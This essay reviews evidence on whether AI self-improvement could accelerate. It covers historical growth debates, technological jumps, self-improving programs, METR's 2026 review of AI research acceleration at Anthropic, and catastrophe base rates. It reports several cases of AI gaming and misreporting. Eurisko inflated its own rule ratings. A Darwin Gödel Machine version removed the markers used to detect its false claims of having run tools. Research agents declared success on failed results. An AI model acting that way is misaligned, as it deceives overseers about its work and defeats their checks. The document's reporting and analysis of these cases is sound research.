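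In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who disagreed with much of Garfinkel's analysis, showed how much the evidence for a speed-up in growth depends on a few population estimates. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by 13,000, which nobody believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase over the earlier period. That is quite believable, so the evidence of a speed-up disappears.

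Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which would make *B* equal to 1, even though any value above zero leads to an explosion. Garfinkel's estimate from population data up to 1700 gave a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, which means no acceleration, and comes close to Roodman's 0.55, so data of this quality can't show whether *B* is above zero. Roodman agreed that growth may have sped up in episodes and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are over.

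Christiano still thinks continued acceleration is the best single guess. He summarizes the historical evidence on an imminent takeoff as "maybe, maybe not", and considers even that a large departure from the usual assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. I think the growth record can't support much more than that. Forecasters have a reason not to dismiss acceleration, but they can't use the record to predict its date or speed.

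### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) uses recent statistics, which are far better than ancient ones, to examine whether growth is already accelerating. In its model, the answer depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, firms respond to cheaper computing by buying so much more of it that computing takes a growing share of spending. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and inputs that remain scarce hold growth back.

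Hanson describes one of the simulations in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Labour stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Capital slowly takes over the economy and growth accelerates, although innovation never gets faster.

Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with economic data, and four had the wrong sign. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* describes several of the predictions. American productivity wasn't accelerating, the price of investment goods wasn't falling faster and faster relative to wages, and the capital stock wasn't rising rapidly relative to output. Capital's share of national income was rising, as the model predicts, but only modestly. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

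These results are good evidence that computers had not caused explosive economic growth by the mid-2010s. They are weaker evidence about self-modifying AI, because the acceleration in the model comes from replacing labour across the economy and doesn't require AI to do any research. An AI company's research could speed up a great deal before the effect appeared in national statistics.

Even an acceleration across the economy might come with little warning. Christiano imagines an automated sector that doubles every year or two. By the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth. If it doubles every eighteen months, six years earlier it made up less than 1% of the economy and added only about a third of a point, which would be hard to distinguish from the extra growth of an ordinary good year. If AI research speeds up sharply while Nordhaus's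 indicators stay flat, forecasters should stop relying on his tests as an alarm.

### Sudden jumps in technological trends

Averages for a whole economy can also hide an abrupt advance in one technology. The research group AI Impacts searched history for such advances to help judge whether AI might make one. It measured each advance by how many years it would have taken at the previous rate of progress. For example, if the record length for a bridge had been rising by five metres a year and a new bridge beat the record by 600 metres, that would be a jump of about 120 years.

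AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* classes a jump of 10 to 100 years of progress as moderate and one of at least 100 years as large. It examines 38 trends from 21 case studies and finds 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Fifteen of the trends, or 39%, had at least one large jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) uses a stricter count, covering 37 trends and including only jumps that clearly broke with the earlier pattern. It finds ten events that caused large jumps.

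AI Impacts (2015) describes the 39% as a loose upper bound on how often large jumps occur in similar trends, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain one. AI Impacts (2019) adds that the selection followed no formal procedure and probably favoured large jumps heavily. The count of jumps is also partly arbitrary because, as a note to Grace's article explains, one event can cause jumps in many trends, and people can define as many similar trends as they like. A forecaster therefore can't take the 39% as the chance that AI will make a large jump.

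The figure also covers the whole recorded history of each trend, which may be centuries, while most AI forecasts cover a decade or two. If, hypothetically, the 38 trends averaged 200 years each, 39 large jumps would mean about one per trend every 195 years.

Measuring jumps in years of progress is also a problem for AI. On a trend that grows 1% a year, a century of progress multiplies performance by 2.7. On one that doubles every year, it multiplies performance by about 10^30, so almost nothing could count as a large jump. Even ten years of progress would be a thousandfold improvement. AI could therefore change faster than governments could respond without ever producing a jump by this definition. A survey of randomly chosen trends would give a much better base rate, and if few of those trends had large jumps, forecasters would have to abandon the 39% even as a rough guide.

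### From apes to humans

The human mind is the most famous candidate for a sudden leap in ability. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) names Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the leading advocates of a similarly fast leap in AI. Yudkowsky debated the point with Hanson on Overcoming Bias in 2008 and developed his argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

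The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, a short time in evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains but have the same main parts. Yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small change in the design of a mind can make an enormous difference to what it can do. He also doubts that each further gain in intelligence was much harder to find than the last, because natural selection worked by the same slow method throughout. An AI might improve faster still because, unlike an ape, it could redesign itself.

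Hanson accepts that the biological change may have been small, but he mostly credits culture. Once people could reliably copy what others had learned and add to it, knowledge built up over generations. A single human raised alone would not invent much. On this view, the change in the brain made it possible to accumulate knowledge, but doing so took a very long time.

The dates favour Hanson on that point. By his estimates, foragers' output doubled only about nine times in nearly two million years. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* dates *Homo sapiens* to perhaps 300,000 years ago and the lasting moves to farming, cities and states to between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago, so our species had no lasting farming societies for about 95% of its existence. It is hard to see why farming took so long if brains alone were enough.

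But machines might accumulate knowledge faster than foragers did. Developers train AI models on a large part of what humans have written, so a new model starts with much of the culture that took people so long to build. Copies of a model could also pass on a discovery in minutes. Hanson counters that useful knowledge is spread across many people and firms, who trade and copy improvements. He expects the whole economy to speed up together, without one system leaving everyone else behind. Sotala's review of research on expertise adds another reason for caution, because it finds that people become skilled only where they get good feedback on their mistakes, as weather forecasters do and intelligence analysts often don't. An AI would face the same obstacle in any field where results take years to arrive, although Sotala still thinks a leap within days or weeks is plausible.

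Christiano criticises the analogy on different grounds in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution selected chimpanzees and their ancestors for survival and reproduction, and the ability to develop technology contributed very little to either. Simple changes that would have made an ape far better at technology could therefore go unused for millions of years. Once that ability began to aid survival and reproduction, progress looked sudden. AI companies, by contrast, try to make their systems useful from the start, so they should find the simple improvements early and progress should be smoother.

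This reply considerably weakens the inference from apes to AI, but it assumes that developers are targeting the right ability. A company that trained models mainly to predict text or answer exam questions might overlook a simple change that would make them much better at research, just as evolution did. The assumption becomes more likely to hold as companies begin to measure and reward research ability directly.

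Yudkowsky and Hanson also expect AI to develop differently. Yudkowsky's version of the precedent would be weakened if research ability rose steadily with spending over many generations of models and small design changes brought only small gains. Hanson's would be weakened if one AI system, cut off from other people's discoveries, improved much faster than the rest of the industry. In either case, the evolution of human intelligence would still be a single episode, which is not enough to establish a base rate.

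### Electricity and the slow spread of new technology

Electric motors are the standard example of a powerful technology that took decades to show its value. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century and took roughly two more decades to reach half.

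Part of the delay came from the buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners first replaced only the engine with a large electric motor, which saved little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the floor to suit the flow of work. That required new buildings, new skills and managers willing to scrap equipment that still worked.

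The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) to forecast that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption can go no faster than people, organisations and institutions change, and expect it to be even slower in areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

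Electricity is at least as good a precedent as the growth surges for predicting how soon AI will change ordinary life. It has a known mechanism and good records, and other general technologies, including computers, took similarly long to raise productivity. It fits less well for predicting how fast AI can improve AI. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without first persuading a hospital or rebuilding a factory, and that research already happens on computers. Anthropic's use of Claude to write most of its code shows how quickly an AI company can adopt its own product.

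But writing code is only part of research. Experiments also need chips, which companies buy partly with revenue from customers who adopt AI at their own pace. Slow adoption in the wider economy could therefore still limit progress in AI laboratories, though investors can make up for the missing revenue for a while. Forecasters can test this by tracking the time between new generations of models. If laboratories hand most of their research to AI and progress still doesn't speed up, the electricity precedent applies to them too. If progress speeds up within a year or two, without a long reorganisation, forecasters should apply that precedent only to the wider economy.

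### A century of history in ten years

If research speeds up while institutions keep their usual pace, the mismatch itself could be dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate this by imagining that everything discovered between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the decade after 1925. In this scenario, the first moon landing happens in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

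If every process had sped up equally, history would have followed the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer another version, in which technology advances at its actual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have to make the same decisions with a tenth of the time to think. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would probably have led to a different and much riskier course.

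MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on current trends, not the thought experiment, as evidence that such a speed-up will happen. They estimate that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times. Together, these trends would multiply the amount of research AI can do by about 25 each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They argue that once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

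Part of that growth comes from building more chips, so it wouldn't by itself be self-sustaining acceleration. Doing 25 times as much research also doesn't produce 25 times as much progress, and how much it does produce depends on the returns to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to speed up less. The compressed century would be a poor guide if the gains stayed within mathematics and software, or if AI advisers helped governments reach good decisions as quickly as new problems arrived.

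## Programs and tools that have improved themselves

Some programs have already worked on their own code, or on the tools and chips they depend on. These programs are the closest precedents for self-modifying AI because they share its mechanism. No documented case has led to self-sustaining acceleration, so a forecaster needs to know what stopped the self-improvement in each case and whether the same thing would stop it in an AI system.

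### Compilers, Eurisko and chip design

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can translate itself. Suppose a programmer adds an optimisation that makes compiled programs run 20% faster. The old compiler translates the new one, which produces faster programs but still runs at the old speed. When the new compiler translates its own source code, the resulting copy runs 20% faster. Compiling it again changes nothing, because the same rules applied to the same text give the same result. The build procedure for GCC, a widely used free compiler, checks for this by compiling GCC three times and confirming that the last two results match.

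Each optimisation therefore speeds up the compiler once, and the next gain requires somebody to think of another optimisation, because a faster compiler is no better at finding new ones. In the 1990s the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting estimated that work on compiler optimisation doubled the speed of programs only about every eighteen years.

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford around 1980, searched for new ideas using rules of thumb, such as examining extreme cases. Some of these rules could modify others. Lenat entered it in a national tournament of Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of warships on a fixed budget. Eurisko won in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers changed the tournament's rules. Lenat regularly weeded out the program's bad ideas, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for winning.

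Eurisko also sometimes raised the ratings of its rules without improving them. One rule earned a high rating by listing itself as a creator of other successful rules. In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown explained that such programs make discoveries only while small changes to their code tend to produce meaningful ideas. This was true of the elementary mathematics explored by Lenat's earlier program, AM, but much less true of Eurisko's longer, more complicated rules. Lenat concluded that the programs lacked common-sense knowledge and spent the following decades entering it by hand. Most of what we know about Eurisko comes from his own accounts, so Eurisko is weak evidence about how much a similar program could have improved itself.

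Chip design is a much longer-running loop. Engineers use software to arrange the billions of transistors on a new chip, which nobody could do by hand, and the new chips run better design software. Yet *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress stayed fast because companies kept hiring. The software did only part of the work, and people still had to invent manufacturing methods and build the factories.

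### The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve

Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. They began with a simple coding agent built on a language model. In each round, an agent from an archive studied tasks it had failed and changed its own code. The researchers' program then tested the new version on programming problems. Versions that still worked joined the archive, including some that scored worse than their parents, because a poor version sometimes led to a good one.

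After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, up from 20% at the start. On a second test, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had written themselves better editing tools and a way to compare several attempted solutions. Many of the gains remained when the researchers swapped in a different language model.

These are large gains, but the scores probably overstate how useful the agent became. *Notes*, by the AI-testing non-profit METR, reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code it examined from other recent agents, even though that code had passed SWE-bench's tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed its evaluation, as Eurisko had. When the researchers asked it to stop falsely claiming to have run its tools, one version removed the markers they used to detect the false claims. The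 system's language model stayed fixed, which probably limited how far it could improve.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, fed some of its gains back into Gemini, the model behind it. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve made one calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. DeepMind called the gains moderate and said the feedback loop took months.

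The two training figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5% of the training time, so training would have been only about 5% shorter even if AlphaEvolve had made the calculation instantaneous. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI research to produce many such "growth spurts", and they give two reasons a spurt would end. First, a process that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Second, once AI has sped up one part of the work, the other parts take up most of the remaining time. If training has two stages of 50 hours each and AI makes one of them ten times faster, the total drops from 100 hours to 55, and no further work on that stage can bring it below 50.

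Self-improvement in compilers, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve stopped in each case at a part of the process that the program couldn't improve. An AI system able to improve every part wouldn't have this limit, so these cases can't rule out acceleration. But they give forecasters a reason to ask which parts of AI research still depend on people, chips or slow experiments.

### The Morris worm

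None of these programs did serious harm, but a much simpler one did. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer over the internet by guessing passwords and exploiting known kinds of software flaws. It was supposed to check whether a machine already had a copy. Morris feared that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he had the program ignore that answer one time in seven. That was far too often, and copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use.

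The usual estimate is that the Morris worm reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet, though this was little more than a guess. American government auditors estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. A friend of Morris sent out instructions for stopping the worm, but the disruption to the network delayed them. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm's code and distributed fixes within a couple of days.

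The worm never improved itself, so it is a precedent for loss of control and damage, but not for how fast a system might improve itself. It shows that an author can lose control of an unintelligent program because of one badly chosen number. It can't provide a base rate, because people remember it for having spread, and nobody has counted the self-copying programs that failed to spread. A self-modifying system might also be harder to contain. The worm's code stayed the same, so defenders had to work out its methods only once, whereas a program that could rewrite itself might find a new way in after each fix.

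### When a loop speeds up

Economists have a standard model for deciding whether a self-improvement loop will speed up or fade. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how efficiently it uses computing power. In the economist Charles Jones's model of research,

yearly gain in *A* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

where *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once. It is usually below 1, since researchers get in one another's way and duplicate work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as *A* rises.

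Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*). If people do the research and their number stays fixed, growth slows as *A* rises. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed supply of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then

growth rate = constant × *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

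Better software raises the growth rate by adding researchers, but lowers it by using up the easier ideas. Growth speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β*. This is the same as the earlier condition that the returns to research, *r*, must be above 1, because *r* equals *λ*/*β*. A nuclear chain reaction has a similar threshold, since it grows only if each fission causes more than one further fission on average.

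To see how much *r* matters, set *β* at 1 and let the first doubling of *A* take a year. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take just under six years, and the eleventh takes three months. At *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so ten doublings take about twenty years and the eleventh takes four. (Strictly, *λ* would have to be 1.2 in the fast case. With *λ* at 1 and the same *r*, the factor is 0.89 instead of 0.87.)

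These two futures are very different, but a small error in measuring *r* would be enough to confuse them.

### Estimates of r

When a technology improves steadily, *r* is roughly its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. According to Bloom and colleagues, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, so *r* for chips is around 5. Their figures for the American economy as a whole imply an *r* of about 0.3.

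Chips had an *r* of 5, far above the threshold, but they didn't cause an explosion, because people still did most of the research. Forecasters therefore also need to consider how much of the research the technology can do.

Software should be a better guide to AI, but estimates of *r* for software fall on both sides of 1. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of the research group Epoch AI put *r* at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good public records. Their estimates for several other kinds of software were higher, with wide margins of error. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson reviewed such evidence and thought that *r* for AI software could well be above 1. In a follow-up study, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which allows for both a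 loop that fades quickly and one that speeds up dramatically.

Part of the trouble is that researchers use different measures of progress and disagree about what counts as research input. Staff at leading AI companies have been growing two- to threefold a year in number, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If past progress came mostly from the chips used for experiments, extra AI researchers would achieve less than the historical *r* suggests. The companies seem to value experiments highly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Another study of how well researchers can substitute for experiments was inconclusive.

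### From r to self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues extend the test to the situation AI companies are in now, where AI helps with research without doing all of it. They multiply three quantities:

1. the returns to research, *r*;
2. how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much AI capability increases when its algorithms become more efficient.

AI progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three quantities is above 1. The paper sets the first, *r*, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much research productivity rises with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. The third is how much the index rises with computing power, which the paper sets at 6.5 based on past data. The product is therefore above 1 only if each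 extra point raises research productivity by more than about 15% (1 divided by 6.5). For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

Anthropic's staff had estimated that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high but use it as an upper estimate. They spread the gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in early 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. The gain works out to about 9% per point, below the threshold. They conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the feedback loop appeared to be getting stronger.

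This conclusion depends heavily on *r*. The paper lists several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and each implies a different *r* and a different threshold if research input triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.4 | 42% |
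| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | Initial training, the paper's choice | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of training, a newer estimate | 2.1 | 7% |

With the fastest estimate, the threshold drops to 7%, which the 9% figure already exceeds. But there are also errors in the other direction. The fourfold productivity gain is probably exaggerated, and research input may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower *r* for the same rate of progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation therefore can't determine whether AI has crossed the threshold, but it shows what companies would have to measure to find out.

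An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. Five successive gains of 15% amount to a doubling, so if research productivity doubled within the latest five points, the loop would pass the paper's test, however slow the earlier gains were.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. AI might improve quickly at tasks that a computer can check but slowly at choosing worthwhile questions. Acceleration would then show up first in software and mathematics. Some algorithmic improvements may also work only in larger models, in which case progress would stall without more computing power, even if AI supplied unlimited research labour.

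### The time each cycle takes

The formula with *λ* and *β* treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped to produce the next. Real AI systems improve in steps. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this makes the most extreme kind of growth much harder to achieve. (Ord uses the letter *r* for 1+*λ*−*β*, which is a different number but passes 1 at the same point.)

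He calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the generation time. If capability starts at 2 and each cycle adds the square of its current level, it grows to 6, then 42, then 1,806. Capability is still finite after any finite number of cycles, but the continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity in half the time of a single cycle. With steps, reaching infinite capability by a fixed date would require infinitely many cycles before that date, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero.

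The time per cycle would also have to shrink quickly enough for the total to stay finite. Halving it each time is enough, as in Yudkowsky's example of AI researchers who keep doubling their own speed. But if the cycles take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, and improvement never becomes infinite within a finite time. The size of the gain in each cycle matters surprisingly little. The gains can be small as long as they add up without limit, but the cycles must shorten fast enough even if the gains are enormous.

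Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as an agent rewriting the software around its own model, take seconds, but they probably run out of improvements quickly, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's limits suggest. Finding a better way to train a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. In the example with *r* at 1.2, the twentieth doubling would have to happen in less than four weeks. If a training cycle still took months, each cycle would have to produce several doublings.

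Ord thinks it quite plausible that an explosion would go through phases. At first, people set the pace and growth is exponential. As AI takes over, cycles shorten and growth accelerates. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off near some limit. In that case, Roodman's curve for the world economy, which reaches infinity on a particular date, would be misleading for everything after the second phase.

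Self-improvement can be dangerous even if growth never becomes infinite. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and so on, it would never become infinite, but it would grow about 310-fold in a year. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up, like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, could be dangerous. For a risk forecast, how short the cycles can become therefore matters more than whether growth would be infinite in theory. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

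He also warns that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because a loop's returns can change later. An estimate of *r* above 1 today is still evidence for continued acceleration.

### Anthropic's figures and METR's reviews

Much of the direct evidence about AI speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic. The company found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It also compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Code output and isolated decisions are only parts of research, so neither figure measures how much faster the models themselves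 improved.

In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that included too few staff and asked overly coarse questions. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

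The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff studied internal data and test scores for unreleased models, and conducted about fifteen interviews. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

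METR was slightly more cautious overall. Its view, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. On those figures, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

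The finding deserves to be taken seriously because METR had data that no outsider had seen before and, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also saw signs that some growth rates were still rising, which would make its estimate too low. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details could help others speed up, but accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check.

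The largest reported gains come from informal polls and deserve the least weight. Employees using the company's best internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. If research productivity really had doubled between two models less than five index points apart, the increase would pass the test set by Cunningham and colleagues. But Infobae notes that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

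### Whether a doubling means self-sustaining acceleration

A doubled rate of progress does not by itself show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause, but the company's supply of chips was still growing. More importantly, a loop with *r* below 1 can speed up for a while. If cheap AI assistance suddenly doubles the amount of research, progress speeds up, then slows as ideas get harder to find. A further doubling of the rate, with the chip supply growing no faster than before, would be much stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop. A return towards the old rate would suggest that 2026 was one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect.

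Anthropic's safety policy uses a simpler threshold, which is met when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single doubling isn't enough to show whether it compounds.

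METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that was likely to halt progress over the following twelve months. This weakens the argument that AI research will soon stall as earlier loops did. However, METR had little confidence in this finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

Forecasts from 2025 already look somewhat low. In a METR study that August, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective compute (computing power combined with better algorithms) would triple by 2029. METR's 2026 estimate of a doubling within about a year makes that tripling more plausible, but doesn't settle the question because it concerns test scores at one company.

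### Research that agents still do badly

The equation for *r* assumes that AI does all the research, but Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant. Attempts to hand over whole projects have had poor results. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), Trehan and Chopra asked a team of AI agents to produce four machine-learning papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed while the agents were running or evaluating experiments. The fourth paper was accepted, but at an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors. The agents drifted from their plans, declared success when the results had obviously failed, and designed weak experiments.

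In one study, expert reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas higher than ideas from people. When researchers later carried out a selection of both, ratings fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about what the newest models can do. They still show why a high score for proposing ideas or writing code shouldn't count as a high score for research.

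More recent tests also show uneven results. Cunningham and colleagues report that leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fail at complicated debugging. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

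Outsiders can avoid some of these problems by counting discoveries. In August 2026, Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had changed the rate of discovery. Such a count doesn't depend on employees' impressions or a company's permission. It can still mislead if AI mainly produces easy discoveries, or if researchers publish less because their employers want to keep methods secret. Forecasters should therefore record how important each discovery was and how much of the work people did. If agents begin to produce important training methods without people proposing the ideas or fixing failed attempts, human work will limit progress less than it did for Eurisko and chip design.

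## Natural hazards, epidemics and newly arrived species

Growth surges and self-improving programs are precedents for how fast AI might change. To estimate how much harm it might do, forecasters look at plagues, wars, asteroid strikes and animal extinctions. These records are long, and some contain enough cases to estimate how often such events happen. But none of the harm came from a machine acting on its own, so forecasters have to judge how much of each record applies to AI.

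### Catastrophes since 1500

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He divided each event's death toll by the world population when it began, and kept those that killed at least 1% of humanity in less than ten years. Of the seventeen events that qualified, eleven happened after 1500, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year.

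Steinhardt's draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists all 17 events. The 11 since 1500 are six famines, three epidemics and the two world wars. The Second World War was the deadliest of these, killing 3.1% of humanity. Of the 17, only the Black Death (27%) and the Plague of Justinian in the 540s (15%) killed more than a tenth of humanity.

Steinhardt found that the chance of an event that kills at least a share *r* of humanity is roughly proportional to 1/*r*, so a death toll ten times as large is ten times as rare. With a rate of 2% a year for death tolls of 1%, the rule is

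yearly chance ≈ 0.0002 / *r*

For a death toll of 10%, this gives a 0.2% chance per year, or once in 500 years. Over 25 years, the chance is about 5%.

That 5% depends on the fitted rule, because no event since 1500 came close to killing 10% of humanity. The absence of such an event is only weak evidence against the rule, since a rate of 0.2% a year would give about a one-in-three chance of none in five centuries. But a direct count of two events in the list's roughly 2,250 years gives a lower rate of just under 0.1% a year, or about 2% over 25 years. Chroniclers were probably more likely to miss a famine that killed 1% of humanity than a plague that killed 15%. If so, the full list makes the largest catastrophes look too common relative to the smaller ones, and 2% is the better estimate.

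Nothing on the list happened after 1945. At 2% a year, an eighty-year gap would occur by chance about one time in five, so the gap alone doesn't show the world has become safer. But Steinhardt thinks better food production and storage may have permanently reduced famines. Famines also have the least in common with AI, and without them the list has only five catastrophes since 1500, or about 1% a year.

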